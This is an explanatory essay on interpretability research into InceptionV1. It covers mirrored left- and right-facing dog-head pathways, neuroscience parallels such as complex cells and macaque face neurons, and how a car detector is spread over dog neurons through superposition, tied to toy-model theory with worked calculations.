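Flipping some of the training photographs left to right could explain the mirrored pathways. People who train image networks often do this because a flipped photograph of a dog still shows a dog. But Szegedy and colleagues mention mirrored images only for testing, when they ran 144 crops of each image through the network, half of them mirrored. They describe training with crops of different sizes and shapes and changes in colour and lighting, but don't mention flips.

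Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, tested the effect of flips in other networks. They start from a thought experiment in which an untrained network is copied with every filter flipped. The original trains on photographs, and the copy trains on flipped versions of them in the same order. The copy ends up as an exact mirror image of the original. If flipped photographs are as common as unflipped ones, the two training runs are equally likely. Researchers have also conjectured that two networks trained on the same data are usually almost the same once their channels are put in matching order. If so, the original must nearly match its own mirror image, and every filter would be roughly symmetric or have a mirrored twin.

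Researchers measured how close a real network comes to having only symmetric filters and exact mirror-image twins. They flipped all its filters, reordered the channels to match the original as well as possible, and averaged the two sets of weights. If every filter is symmetric or has an exact twin, averaging changes nothing. Otherwise it blurs the filters and lowers accuracy. They trained about twenty networks of each type on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. All the networks used VGG11, an ordinary convolutional design.

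| Training | Accuracy | Share of accuracy lost after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| No flipped photographs | 87.9% | 5.0% |
| Flipped photographs | 90.1% | 4.0% |
| Flipped photographs, plus a penalty for answering differently | 89.2% | 0.2% |
| Mirrored pairs built into the design | 89.9% | 0.1% |

Training on flipped photographs made the networks somewhat more symmetric, but a penalty on any difference between the network's outputs for a photograph and its mirror image had a much larger effect. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained with an older standard recipe lost 3.8 per cent of its accuracy (2.9 percentage points), and one trained with the penalty lost 0.5 per cent. Earlier work had found a loss of 20 percentage points from averaging two separately trained ResNet-50s. So even without the penalty, a network resembles its own mirror image much more than it resembles another network.

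Mirrored training images probably help, but InceptionV1 could have developed its pairs without them, because ordinary photographs already show animals facing both ways. Bökman and Kahl also describe a case where a network does not need such pairs. If every picture contains a feature in both orientations, the network can detect just one of them and still treat flipped pictures alike. This would not work for the dog-head circuit, because a dog in profile shows only one side of its head.

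### Simple cells, complex cells and HMAX

The name "complex Gabor" comes from vision science. In the cat's visual cortex, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found "simple" cells, which respond to a bar or edge of a certain orientation at a particular place, and "complex" cells, which also prefer a certain orientation but respond to it over a range of positions. In their 1962 account, a complex cell gets its input from several simple cells with the same preferred orientation and slightly different positions. Conv2d0 and conv2d1 repeat this arrangement, although nobody designed conv2d1 to do so.

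Maximilian Riesenhuber and Tomaso Poggio turned the idea into a model of object recognition in 1999. Their model, later known as HMAX, alternates layers of two kinds of units. The first kind adds up weighted inputs from different features and responds best when they match a template, similar to a logical AND. The second takes the maximum over units that detect the same feature at slightly different positions or sizes, similar to a logical OR. Repeating the two steps gives units that respond to more complicated patterns and tolerate more variation.

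The alternation answers the problem of the snout and the ear, because the model checks which parts occur together before it accepts several versions.

A maximum differs from the sum in a union over cases. With two cases at full strength, the sum is 2 and the maximum is 1, so a HMAX unit does not become more active just because two versions are present. A ReLU network can compute the maximum exactly, since

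$$\max(L, R) = L + \mathrm{ReLU}(R - L),$$

but this takes inhibition in one direction only. In the dog-head circuit the inhibition goes both ways. At half strength, the earlier toy version of that circuit matches the maximum when the two cases are equal or one is absent, and falls below it in between.

HMAX also fixes its pooling steps in advance, whereas InceptionV1 had to learn which neurons to combine in a union. Szegedy and colleagues cite a later model of this type, which uses fixed Gabor filters of several sizes, as a precedent for processing images at several scales. They point out that their own network learns all its filters.

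### Face cells that accept both profiles

Macaque monkeys have neurons that closely resemble the final dog-head neurons. Freiwald and Tsao (2010), in *Functional Compartmentalization and Viewpoint Generalization Within the Macaque Face-Processing System*, used brain scans of two monkeys to find regions that respond to faces, then recorded from single neurons in four of those regions. The monkeys saw images of 25 people, each in eight head orientations.

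In the two middle regions, ML and MF, neurons that responded most to a profile responded to only the left or only the right one. Further forward, in region AL, 92 of 215 neurons responded at least twice as strongly to a full profile as to a frontal face, and these neurons responded to both profiles. Their weaker profile response was on average 92 per cent of the stronger one. Freiwald and Tsao also tested 57 AL neurons with computer-generated heads turned in many directions, and 43 had two separate peaks at mirror-image positions. Neurons with this mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning distinguish a profile from a frontal view but not a left profile from a right one. In a fourth region, AM, neurons responded to particular people almost regardless of viewpoint.

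The neurons responded after an average of 88 milliseconds in ML and MF, 104 in AL and 124 in AM, which fits a sequence of stages. Freiwald and Tsao propose that an AL neuron pools neurons for the left and right profiles of the same person, which is a union over cases. In their model, though, profile and frontal neurons inhibit each other, as do neurons for different people, while in InceptionV1 the inhibition is between left and right. Freiwald and Tsao also inferred their model from the neurons' responses without tracing the connections between the cells, whereas every weight in InceptionV1 is available.

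The evidence in humans is less clear. The review *Representational geometry* reports mirror-symmetric responses to faces in many higher visual areas and interprets them as a sign that the brain pools mirrored features. *Mapping macaque to human cortex with natural scene responses* (2025) mentions a study that found such responses in one face area but not another, and notes an objection that simple image properties could produce the same result.

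### Why object recognition leads to mirror symmetry

A convolutional network can develop the same tuning without training on faces. In *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024) rendered 225 three-dimensional objects from nine angles, from left profile to right profile, with equal brightness and contrast. They showed the pictures to AlexNet, an earlier ImageNet network. For each layer, they measured how much its activity differed between every pair of views, then correlated this table of differences with the same table after swapping left and right. A high correlation means the layer separates different views but treats mirrored views alike.

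For faces, chairs, aeroplanes, tools and animals, the correlation was below 0.1 throughout the convolutional layers and above 0.6 from the first fully connected layer, where each neuron receives input from the whole image. An untrained AlexNet showed no such jump. Farzmahdi and colleagues got a very similar result when they replaced the first fully connected layer with an average of each channel over all positions, so the jump doesn't depend on special weights in that layer.

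Their explanation is that training makes the convolutional channels roughly equivariant, so flipping the picture flips each channel's map of activations. Averaging the map then removes the difference, because activity on the left contributes as much as the same activity on the right.

To find out what in the training causes the first step, they trained a small network design on four sets of images:

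| Training images | Labels | Mirror-symmetric tuning for faces |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | Ten classes | Considerable |
| House-number digits | Ten digits | Very low |
| Digits, half of them flipped | A flipped 7 still counts as a 7 | Considerable |
| Digits, half of them flipped | A flipped 7 belongs to a new class | Low |

The last two networks were trained on identical pictures, so the difference must come from the labels. Mirrored pictures were enough only when the network was also rewarded for giving a picture and its mirror image the same answer. This agrees with the large effect of Bökman and Kahl's penalty. The CIFAR-10 network developed the tuning without flipped pictures added to its training, which supports the idea that InceptionV1 did not need them either.

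This mechanism seems different from the dog-head circuit. In AlexNet, flipping the picture moves activity within a channel. In InceptionV1's mirrored pathways, it also moves activity from one neuron to another. The flip swaps $A_L$ and $A_R$, the average activations of a left-facing and a right-facing neuron, so averaging over positions does not produce invariance unless the network also adds $A_L$ and $A_R$.

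The final dog-head neuron adds the left-facing and right-facing cases, and if the weights are exactly mirrored, its activation map flips when the picture does. Farzmahdi and colleagues need this kind of channel for their first step. They mention a map that highlights noses in profile whichever way they face, which could come from a union of left-facing and right-facing nose detectors or from a filter with symmetric weights. Bökman and Kahl found that ordinary networks seem to learn a mixture of symmetric channels and mirrored pairs, so both probably occur in the same network.

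The findings conflict more on whether the arrangement of parts matters. Farzmahdi and colleagues kept only the quarter of each object's pixels that mattered most to the mirror-symmetric neurons, then randomly rearranged the remaining pieces. The mirror-symmetric tuning largely survived, so in AlexNet's first fully connected layer it depends mainly on local features rather than their overall layout. This is closer to a detector for a jumble of parts than to the circuit Olah and colleagues describe for dog heads. The two findings are compatible if layout matters within a piece, such as a snout with its nose and mouth, but not over larger distances. They also concern different stages of different networks, since the dog-head union happens four modules before InceptionV1 averages over the whole image. Running the same shuffling test on the dog-head neurons of mixed4c would show how much of the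 head's layout they require.

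## How does a clean car detector end up spread over dog neurons?

The unions described so far join versions of the same thing. In the car circuit, neurons in mixed4b that detect parts of cars feed a car detector in mixed4c. That detector then feeds neurons in mixed4d that mainly detect dogs.

### From wheels and windows to dogs

The car detector is neuron 447 of mixed4c. Its largest weights come from neurons 237, 373 and 491 of mixed4b, which Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues describe in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (2024) as detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies. Olah and colleagues observed that car windows excite the neuron near the top of its 5×5 grid of weights and wheels excite it near the bottom, matching the arrangement of a car. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*), Olah added that the car body excites the neuron almost everywhere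 in the grid, but most strongly in the lower part. He called this a "very simple, crude recipe" for a car. The arrangement of the parts matters, because a wheel above a window would miss the positive weights.

Olah and colleagues found that the car neuron has positive weights to a number of neurons in mixed4d that seem mainly to detect other things, particularly dogs. Their diagram links to three of these, neurons 241, 277 and 417. One might have expected mixed4d to contain another car detector instead, perhaps a more refined one.

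### The argument that the mixing is deliberate

Olah and colleagues conclude that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate". They contrast the circuit with an imaginary network in which detecting cars and detecting dogs are so intertwined that neurons responding to both are hard to avoid. Neuron 4e:55, which responds to cat faces and car fronts, could belong to such a network, since it shows only the mixture. But the car circuit includes an earlier stage, where a neuron in mixed4c responds to cars alone. The network can therefore separate cars from dogs, and it mixes them afterwards.

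"Afterwards" here means in a later layer. Gradient descent adjusts all the layers together, so the trained weights do not show that mixed4d once had its own car detector and lost it during training.

Olah and colleagues believe that spreading the car detector over dog neurons lets the network use fewer neurons and keep them for more important tasks. They do not explain why cars would matter less than dogs at this point in the network, but ImageNet has far more classes of dog than of car. Their condition is that cars and dogs do not occur together, though a car and a dog in different parts of a photograph need not cause confusion, while a dog with its head out of a car window might.

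In June 2020, three months after the essay, Olah listed "Why does it form?" among the open questions about polysemanticity. In the 2024 interview he said that "maybe" the network spreads the car signal over dog neurons because it has little work to do on cars at that stage and is storing the signal for later.

### Five features in four neurons

A small invented code shows how such storage could work. Suppose a layer has four neurons with activations $h = (h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4)$, and each neuron carries one dog feature, such as a snout or an ear. Dog feature 1 produces the pattern $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, dog feature 2 produces $(0, 1, 0, 0)$, and so on. A car has no neuron of its own and produces

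$$c = (0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.5).$$

When several features are present, their patterns add. A neuron in a later layer can read the car with

$$r_{\text{car}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(2\,(c \cdot h - 0.5)\big),$$

where $c \cdot h$ is half the sum of the four activations. Another can read dog feature 1 with

$$r_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(h_1 - \tfrac{1}{3}(h_2 + h_3 + h_4)\Big).$$

| Features present | $h$ | Car reading | Dog 1 reading |
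|---|---|---|---|
| Car | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |
| Dog 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Dog 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Dogs 1 and 2 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.67 |
| Car and dog 1 | (1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 1 |

The four neurons carry five features without error as long as only one feature is present at a time. They need the ReLU to do this, because the car's pattern is half the sum of the four dog patterns, so any weighted sum that gives 0 for every dog feature also gives 0 for the car. The car reading works because it subtracts a threshold large enough to cancel one dog feature but too small to cancel a car.

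Two dog features without a car produce a full-strength false car reading, which is a worse error than those caused by the combination Olah and colleagues warn about, a car and a dog together. When a car appears with dog feature 1, the dog reading is exactly right, because the car raises all four neurons equally and the subtraction removes its effect. The car reading is too high, but a car is present. The false car reading matters for real photographs, since an ordinary dog has a snout, ears and fur all at once. If the mixed4d neurons that carry the car often fire together for a single dog, keeping cars and dogs apart is not enough to prevent false car readings.

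A more elaborate reader, which doubles the smallest of the four activations, would avoid most of these errors. Its output is 1 for a car, either alone or with dog feature 1, and 0 for any one, two or three dog features without a car. ReLUs can compute a minimum as well as a maximum, but doing so for four numbers takes two rounds and therefore extra layers. This reader still gives a false detection when all four dog features are present without a car. No reader could distinguish a car from four dog features at half strength, because both produce the same activations.

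How well a code works therefore depends partly on the decoder used to read it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), includes the decoder in its definition of superposition. The definition has two halves: the features must overlap in direction, and one decoder of a specified type must still be able to read every feature with no more than a specified error.

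Spreading the car more widely also helps. If the car's pattern has length 1 and covers $k$ neurons equally, each of them gets $1/\sqrt{k}$, because the squares of the $k$ values must add up to 1. The overlap between the car and any one dog feature (the dot product of their patterns) is then also $1/\sqrt{k}$. Setting the threshold at that level and rescaling, so that a car still reads 1, gives

$$r_{\text{car}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{c \cdot h - 1/\sqrt{k}}{1 - 1/\sqrt{k}}\right),$$

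which is the earlier formula when $k = 4$.

| Neurons sharing the car, $k$ | Overlap with each dog feature | False car reading from two dog features | Dog features that imitate a full car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 4 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 10 |

When the car feature is spread over more neurons, its overlap with each one shrinks, but the squared overlaps still add up to 1. Spreading divides the interference into smaller pieces without removing it, and a threshold can suppress those pieces if few of them arrive together. The geometric reason, which Olah and colleagues give in a footnote, is that a space with $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles.

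They do not say how large $k$ is for the real car neuron, or how evenly its weights are distributed.

### What the published circuit demonstrates

The car detector has positive weights to several neurons with dog labels. This is good evidence of spreading, but a positive weight does not guarantee that a car activates the later neuron. Negative weights from other car-related neurons, or a low constant $b$, could keep the sum below zero. The neurons' activations on photographs of cars would show whether this happens, but the essay gives no figures for them.

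Showing that mixed4d has no car detector of its own is harder, because the claim covers all 528 of its neurons. An automated search by Rajaram and colleagues, which a later section covers, found the car neuron and its three inputs, but also found other car-detecting neurons in mixed4b, mixed4c and mixed4d. The photographs that activate these neurons most strongly show cars, but the neurons may also respond more weakly to dogs. Both findings could be right if some mixed4d neurons mainly detect cars and dog neurons also carry part of the car signal. Spreading the car signal over dog neurons would then save fewer neurons than the essay suggests.

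The mixed4c car neuron may be pure only in the sense that its strong activations are for cars. In the 2024 interview, Olah said that even very clean neurons in InceptionV1, such as curve detectors, tend to respond to something else when their activation is only about 5 per cent of its maximum. He left open whether these weak responses are noise or a second function.

Storing the car signal is useful only if a later layer can recover it, and the largest gap in the essay is that it does not show this happening. It identifies no later neuron that recovers the car, shows no weights that would do so, and reports no edit that tests for it. The essay claims retrieval only for the dog, stating that the network "can accurately retrieve the dog feature in a later layer". In the four-neuron code, the dog reading is also the one that still works when a dog and a car are both present.

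There is some indirect evidence that information about cars survives. InceptionV1 has no connections that bypass a whole module, so anything the final layer uses to tell a minivan from a pickup must pass through mixed4d. However, it could pass through the additional car neurons, or through neurons for wheels and windows. One layer later, 4e:55 still responds to both car fronts and cat faces, although other neurons in mixed4e might separate them. A direct test would set only the weights from the car neuron to the dog neurons to zero, then measure the effect on later car neurons and on the scores for the car classes. If nothing changed, the car signal in the dog neurons would look more like a side effect than like information stored for later use.

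The other half of Shi and colleagues' definition, the overlap, stands on firmer ground. A neuron can respond to several features without any overlap between their directions, a possibility that *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) mentions but does not study. For instance, the patterns $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 0.5, -0.5, -0.5)$ use the same four neurons, yet their dot product is 0, so neither disturbs a reading of the other. This requires negative numbers, and after a ReLU there are none. Two patterns without negative numbers have a dot product of 0 only if they share no neurons at all. So if cars and dogs both activate the same mixed4d neuron, their patterns must overlap. (Relative to each neuron's average activation the values could still be negative, so this argument does not cover every way of defining a direction.)

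### Why the mixing appears in mixed4d

The layer mixed4d is slightly wider than mixed4c, so if a shortage of neurons causes superposition, the shortage must come from something other than a drop in layer width.

The bottlenecks may be the cause. Going by their channel numbers, neurons 241 and 277 are on the 3×3 branch of mixed4d and neuron 417 is on the 5×5 branch. In Szegedy and colleagues' design, the bottlenecks reduce mixed4c's 512 channels to 144 for the 3×3 branch and only 32 for the 5×5 branch. The car signal has to share those 32 channels with everything else the branch uses. If the car neuron and some dog neuron in mixed4c have similar weights into the bottleneck, the next convolution can do little to separate their signals, and neurons throughout the branch will respond to cars a little as they do to dogs. In that case the mixing would be a by-product of compression, and the neurons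 saved would be in the bottleneck.

But the bottlenecks do not explain why the car detector is clean in mixed4c. That module's bottlenecks are even narrower, at 128 and 24 channels. The car detector, channel 447, is on the 5×5 branch, so its input passes through the 24-channel bottleneck.

The other possible explanation is that mixed4d has more features than neurons. Deeper layers combine parts into many kinds of object, so the number of useful features could grow much faster than the number of channels. Polysemantic neurons first appear in mixed4d, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a later paper on the theory, notes that their share in InceptionV1 rises with depth. Both observations fit this explanation, but showing that features outnumber neurons in mixed4d would require a count of its features, which neither provides.

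### Could the mixing be an accident?

In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) argue that a neuron can also acquire two meanings by chance, even when the network has enough neurons for all its features. A neuron's random initial weights may happen to be larger for two unrelated features, and training then strengthens both. They call the result incidental polysemanticity and say it is compatible with the usual explanation, a shortage of neurons, so a network could contain both kinds.

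*Incidental polysemanticity*, an earlier report on the same project, describes the experiment. A small network receives one of $n$ features at a time, passes it through $m$ hidden neurons and is trained to reproduce it at the output, where a ReLU sets negative values to zero. There are at least as many hidden neurons as features, so every feature could have its own neuron. The training objective also penalizes the size of the hidden activations.

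The penalty makes each feature settle on one neuron. Training strengthens a feature's weights in proportion to their size, while the penalty shrinks them all by the same amount. Suppose a step adds 20 per cent to each weight and subtracts 0.03. A weight of 0.3 then grows to 0.33, and a weight of 0.1 shrinks to 0.09. The gap widens until only the largest weight is left, and the random starting weights mostly determine which one that is.

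Two features start with their largest weight on the same neuron with probability $1/m$. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and at least one of them loses that neuron. If the signs are opposite, they can share it. The neuron is positive for one feature and negative for the other, and the output ReLU removes the unwanted negative signal, so sharing costs nothing. Half of the collisions are of this harmless kind, which gives an expected number of

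$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} \times \frac{1}{2m} \approx \frac{n^2}{4m}$$

polysemantic neurons. The experiments used 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and the counts matched the formula fairly well. With 256 neurons, the formula predicts about 64 polysemantic ones. With 4,096, which is sixteen neurons for every feature, it still predicts about four.

The car circuit counts partly against this account, because its car signal is spread over several neurons in mixed4d. In these experiments, Lecomte reports in a reply to a comment, the weights all ended up at 0 or close to 1 or −1, so each feature sits on a single neuron. InceptionV1 also can't use opposite signs to represent a dog and a car on the same neuron, since a dog neuron's activations cannot go below zero.

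The report suggests that sharing can also be harmless when two features never occur in the same context, because the context then shows which one is present. That could apply to cars and dogs, but it was not part of the main experiment. The penalty on activations is another difference, and the report says that such penalties are uncommon. The finished paper adds noise in the neurons as another possible cause.

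The clean car neuron in mixed4c only partly answers the objection. It shows that the network can detect cars separately, but the weights leading out of it also began as random numbers, and some of them connected cars to future dog neurons from the start. Training would remove those connections only if they caused errors, and they would cause few if cars and dogs rarely appear together. Both accounts require this rare co-occurrence, so confirming it would not favour either. In the experiments, two features never occurred together. A commenter on the report predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if they sometimes did. The project's researchers agreed that the assumption mattered but thought it fairly realistic, because most unrelated features seldom occur together.

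Some evidence from language models counts against pure chance. *Signal in the Noise* (Gong et al., 2026) found that two small models share certain patterns of interference between unrelated features, and that interventions based on those patterns also shift the behaviour of larger models. Accidents of initialization alone should not recur in this way. The same may not be true of image networks, but one could test this by retraining InceptionV1 from different random weights. If the car detector were spread over dog neurons every time, chance would be a poor explanation, although some agreement would be expected anyway because dog neurons are so common in this network.

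Changing the width of mixed4d would separate the two accounts more sharply. If the network mixes cars with dogs because it has too few neurons, a moderately wider layer should give the car its own neuron. If the mixing is incidental, much of it should remain, as it did in the small networks. *Incidental polysemanticity* also proposes a procedure that avoids retraining from scratch. It duplicates a polysemantic neuron, halves the outgoing weights of both copies so that later layers receive the same signal, adds a little noise to the incoming weights, and trains for a few more steps. If the neuron was polysemantic only by accident, the copies might diverge until one responded to dogs and the other to cars.

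## How much of the later theory of superposition was already there in 2020?

Most of the qualitative idea was already in the 2020 essay *Zoom In*, which explained superposition in a few short paragraphs and a footnote. In September 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition*, by a team from Anthropic and Harvard that was led by Nelson Elhage and included Olah, turned the idea into a theory with equations and tested it on small networks. One of the conditions in *Zoom In* was stricter than necessary, and its footnote on geometry suggested more room for extra features than there may be.

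### What *Zoom In* contained, and what came before it

Olah and colleagues concluded from the car circuit that a network can save neurons by spreading a feature over neurons that also detect other features, as long as the features involved do not occur together. They added in a footnote that there is room for this because a space with many dimensions has exponentially many almost orthogonal directions. They were cautious about the reason, writing that a circuit spreads a feature "presumably" to fit more features into a limited number of neurons.

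The essay also suggested two remedies for polysemantic neurons. Researchers might "unfold" a network until each such neuron becomes several pure features, or train networks to have no polysemantic neurons in the first place.

The idea had an earlier source in research on language. The web edition of *Toy Models of Superposition* names work by Sanjeev Arora and others as the earliest reference to superposition in artificial neural networks that its authors know of. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, studied word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program learns for each word from the words around it. "Tie" can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or a physical act, but it has only one embedding. They argued that this embedding is approximately a weighted sum,

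$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx \alpha_1 v_{\text{tie1}} + \alpha_2 v_{\text{tie2}} + \alpha_3 v_{\text{tie3}} + \cdots,$$

where each term is the embedding that one sense would have if it were a separate word. In their model, the weight of each sense is its share of the word's occurrences. To test this, they took pairs of unrelated words, replaced both with a single invented word throughout the text, and compared its embedding with the prediction. With 1,000 such pairs and the embedding method GloVe, the average cosine similarity was 0.91, where 1 would mean the same direction.

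The sum alone does not reveal the senses, because there are infinitely many ways to split one vector into several. Arora and colleagues therefore split all the word vectors at once. They looked for about 2,000 directions, called atoms of discourse, so that each word vector was roughly a sum of a few of them. An atom for clothing would appear in the sums for "tie", "shoe" and "jacket". This method, called sparse coding, already does for word embeddings much of what "unfolding" was supposed to do for image networks.

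The mixing happens for different reasons in the two cases. The senses of "tie" share a vector because they share a spelling, and the mixture is the same in every sentence. In the car circuit, the activations depend on what is in the photograph, and Olah and colleagues suggest that the sharing saves space. Arora and colleagues described superposition mathematically and had a way to reverse it, but they did not explain it as a way to save space.

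### The car circuit in miniature

In 2020 nobody had shown that a trained network would use superposition to save space. To find out, Elhage and colleagues built a network in which they knew every feature in advance. It squeezes $n$ features into $m$ dimensions, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to recover them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$$

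Column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction that represents feature $i$. In the car circuit, $x$ corresponds to clean detectors like the one in mixed4c, $h$ to the crowded layer mixed4d, and $x'$ to a later layer that recovers the car. *Zoom In* did not show this last step for cars.

Each feature has two properties. Its sparsity $S$ is the probability that it is absent, in which case $x_i = 0$. Otherwise $x_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Its importance $I_i$ sets how much an error in that feature counts in the training objective:

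$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x_i')^2$$

*Toy Models of Superposition* gives a floppy-ear detector as an example of a feature that would be very important in an ImageNet network, where telling dog breeds apart is a large part of the task.

When a network has two dimensions for five features of different importance, how it represents them depends on how sparse they are. When features are usually present, it represents only the two most important, each in its own dimension. At 80 per cent sparsity, it represents four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represents all five as a pentagon. A network without the final ReLU never represents more features than it has dimensions, however sparse the features are.

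The ReLU matters because it can remove interference. Suppose only feature $i$ is present, with $x_i = 1$. The output for some other feature $j$ should be 0, and the network computes

$$x_j' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_j \cdot W_i + b_j).$$

If the two directions point away from each other, the dot product is negative, the output is 0 and the overlap causes no error. If the dot product is slightly positive, a slightly negative $b_j$ cancels it. The thresholds in the previous section's four-neuron code served the same purpose, but here training found the values. Errors of this kind dominate when features are very sparse, since most inputs then contain one feature or none.

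### When is it worth sharing?

The simplest case has two features and one dimension. Suppose the features are equally important and each is present independently with probability $p = 1 - S$. One option is $W = (1, 0)$, which recovers the first feature perfectly and always outputs the average value for the second, so the expected error is the variance of the second feature, $p/3 - p^2/4$.

The other option is $W = (1, -1)$, which stores the features in opposite directions. The outputs are

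$$x_1' = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad x_2' = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1).$$

If only one feature is present, both outputs are correct. If both are present, each output is too low by the smaller of the two values, so the total expected error is $p^2/3$.

| Probability $p$ that a feature is present | Error if one feature is ignored | Error if both share the dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
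| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.000033 |

Sharing is better when $p$ is below 4/7, or about 0.57. If the second feature has importance $I$ (at most 1) relative to the first, the threshold is $p = 4I/(2 + 5I)$, so a feature a tenth as important as its partner is worth storing only if $p$ is below 0.16. At the threshold, the best weights jump from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, -1)$ with nothing in between, which Elhage and colleagues call a phase change. They trained ten networks at each of many combinations of importance and sparsity, and the results fell into the same regions, where the network ignored the extra feature, stored it in superposition or gave it the whole dimension.

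This account is slightly oversimplified. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved this case exactly, leaving out the constant $b$, and found that some transitions are gradual. He also found that when both features are common and important, there is a further solution with $W_1 \approx W_2 \approx 0.7$, in which the network stores roughly the average of the two features and cannot tell them apart.

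The comparison relaxes the condition in *Zoom In* that cars and dogs do not occur together. If they never did, sharing would cause no error, however common each was. But sharing can still be worthwhile if they sometimes do. When features are independent and each is present with probability $p$, the benefit of storing an extra one is roughly proportional to $p$, and the error from collisions to $p^2$. For example, if cars and dogs each appear at 1 per cent of positions, they coincide at only one position in 10,000. The benefit of sharing can then outweigh the occasional error when they do coincide, as when a dog has its head out of a car window.

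### Fractions of a dimension

In larger toy networks a feature can share its space with many others, so *Toy Models of Superposition* defines how much of a dimension feature $i$ gets:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1, and the sum includes $j = i$. A feature at right angles to all the others has $D_i = 1$. For two features in opposite directions, the sum is $1 + 1$, so each has $D_i = 1/2$. Five features arranged in a regular pentagon each have $D_i = 2/5$, which adds up to the two dimensions available.

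When Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the fraction of a dimension that each feature got clustered at particular values. These included $3/4$, $2/3$, $1/2$ and $2/5$, which correspond to regular arrangements of features: a tetrahedron ($3/4$), a triangle ($2/3$), an opposite pair ($1/2$) and a pentagon ($2/5$). They thought there was a good chance that this geometry was partly specific to the toy model.

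The formula is still useful for the car circuit. Suppose $k$ dog features have a neuron each and a car feature is spread evenly over all $k$ neurons. The car feature overlaps with each dog feature by $1/\sqrt{k}$, so its squared overlaps, including the one with itself, sum to $1 + k \times (1/k) = 2$, and it gets half a dimension whatever $k$ is. Each dog feature gets $k/(k+1)$ of a dimension, which is 0.8 with four neurons and 0.99 with a hundred. By this measure, the dog features lose little when the car is spread widely.

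*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* calls the same quantity capacity. Each feature can have a capacity between 0 and 1, and the total cannot exceed the number of dimensions. Training should allocate capacity so that a little more would reduce the error equally for every feature that has a fraction of a dimension. A feature gets a full dimension if adding capacity would still reduce the error by more than this common rate at capacity 1, and nothing if it would reduce the error by less even at capacity 0. Features share dimensions only if there are diminishing returns to capacity. With increasing returns, each feature gets either a full dimension or none.

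The paper solves this exactly for a network that computes a weighted sum of squares, $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$. The answer depends on the kurtosis $\kappa$ of the features, which is high when a variable is usually near zero and occasionally large. With $\lambda$ as the common rate, features share dimensions when

$$\frac{2\lambda}{\kappa - 1} < v_i < \lambda.$$

Features more important than those that share dimensions get their own dimension, and less important ones get none. If a feature is nonzero with probability $p$, and is then equally likely to be $+c$ or $-c$, its kurtosis is $1/p$. When $p = 0.1$, features that share dimensions can differ in importance by a factor of up to 4.5. When $p = 0.01$, that limit is about 50, and when $p$ is 1/3 or more, features don't share dimensions.

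This gives a precise form to the suggestion that superposition saves neurons for more important tasks, but also complicates it. A feature with a full dimension to itself doesn't overlap with any other feature. So if the car feature overlaps with dog features in mixed4d, those dog features also have less than a full dimension each, and the theory would place them in the middle range of importance along with the car feature.

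### Features that exclude each other

Cars and dogs are not independent, since a position that shows one rarely shows the other. Elhage and colleagues tested the extreme cases of dependence. In an anticorrelated set, only one feature can be present at a time. In a correlated set, all the features are present or absent together, as fur, ears and eyes might be in an image of an animal.

With two pairs of features in two dimensions, the network placed the members of each pair in opposite directions if they were anticorrelated, and at right angles if they were correlated, so that the correlated features in a pair did not interfere with each other. With three correlated pairs in two dimensions, right angles were not possible for all of them, and the members of each pair ended up side by side. When features were more common, the members of a pair merged, and the network stored only their sum.

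A larger experiment, with two correlated sets of ten features and only ten dimensions, resembles the car circuit more closely. Features within each set were almost at right angles, and the overlap was between the sets. In mixed4d, the same arrangement would keep the features for snouts, ears and fur separate from one another, because a single dog has all of them, while car features would overlap with dog features instead of with other car features. This is more specific than anything in *Zoom In*, which shows the car feature spreading over dog neurons but not how the dog features are arranged among themselves. Elhage and colleagues leave open whether the result holds in real networks.

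However, InceptionV1 cannot use the toy solution exactly, because activations cannot be negative after a ReLU. In the toy network $h$ can be negative, so a car could have the pattern $(0.5, 0.5, -0.5, -0.5)$ over four dog neurons. A dog that activates all four at 1 would then have a dot product of 0 with the car. With the pattern $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, the same dog has a dot product of 2, twice that of a real car. The toy results therefore explain why cars should share neurons with dogs, but they understate the interference this sharing causes in mixed4d.

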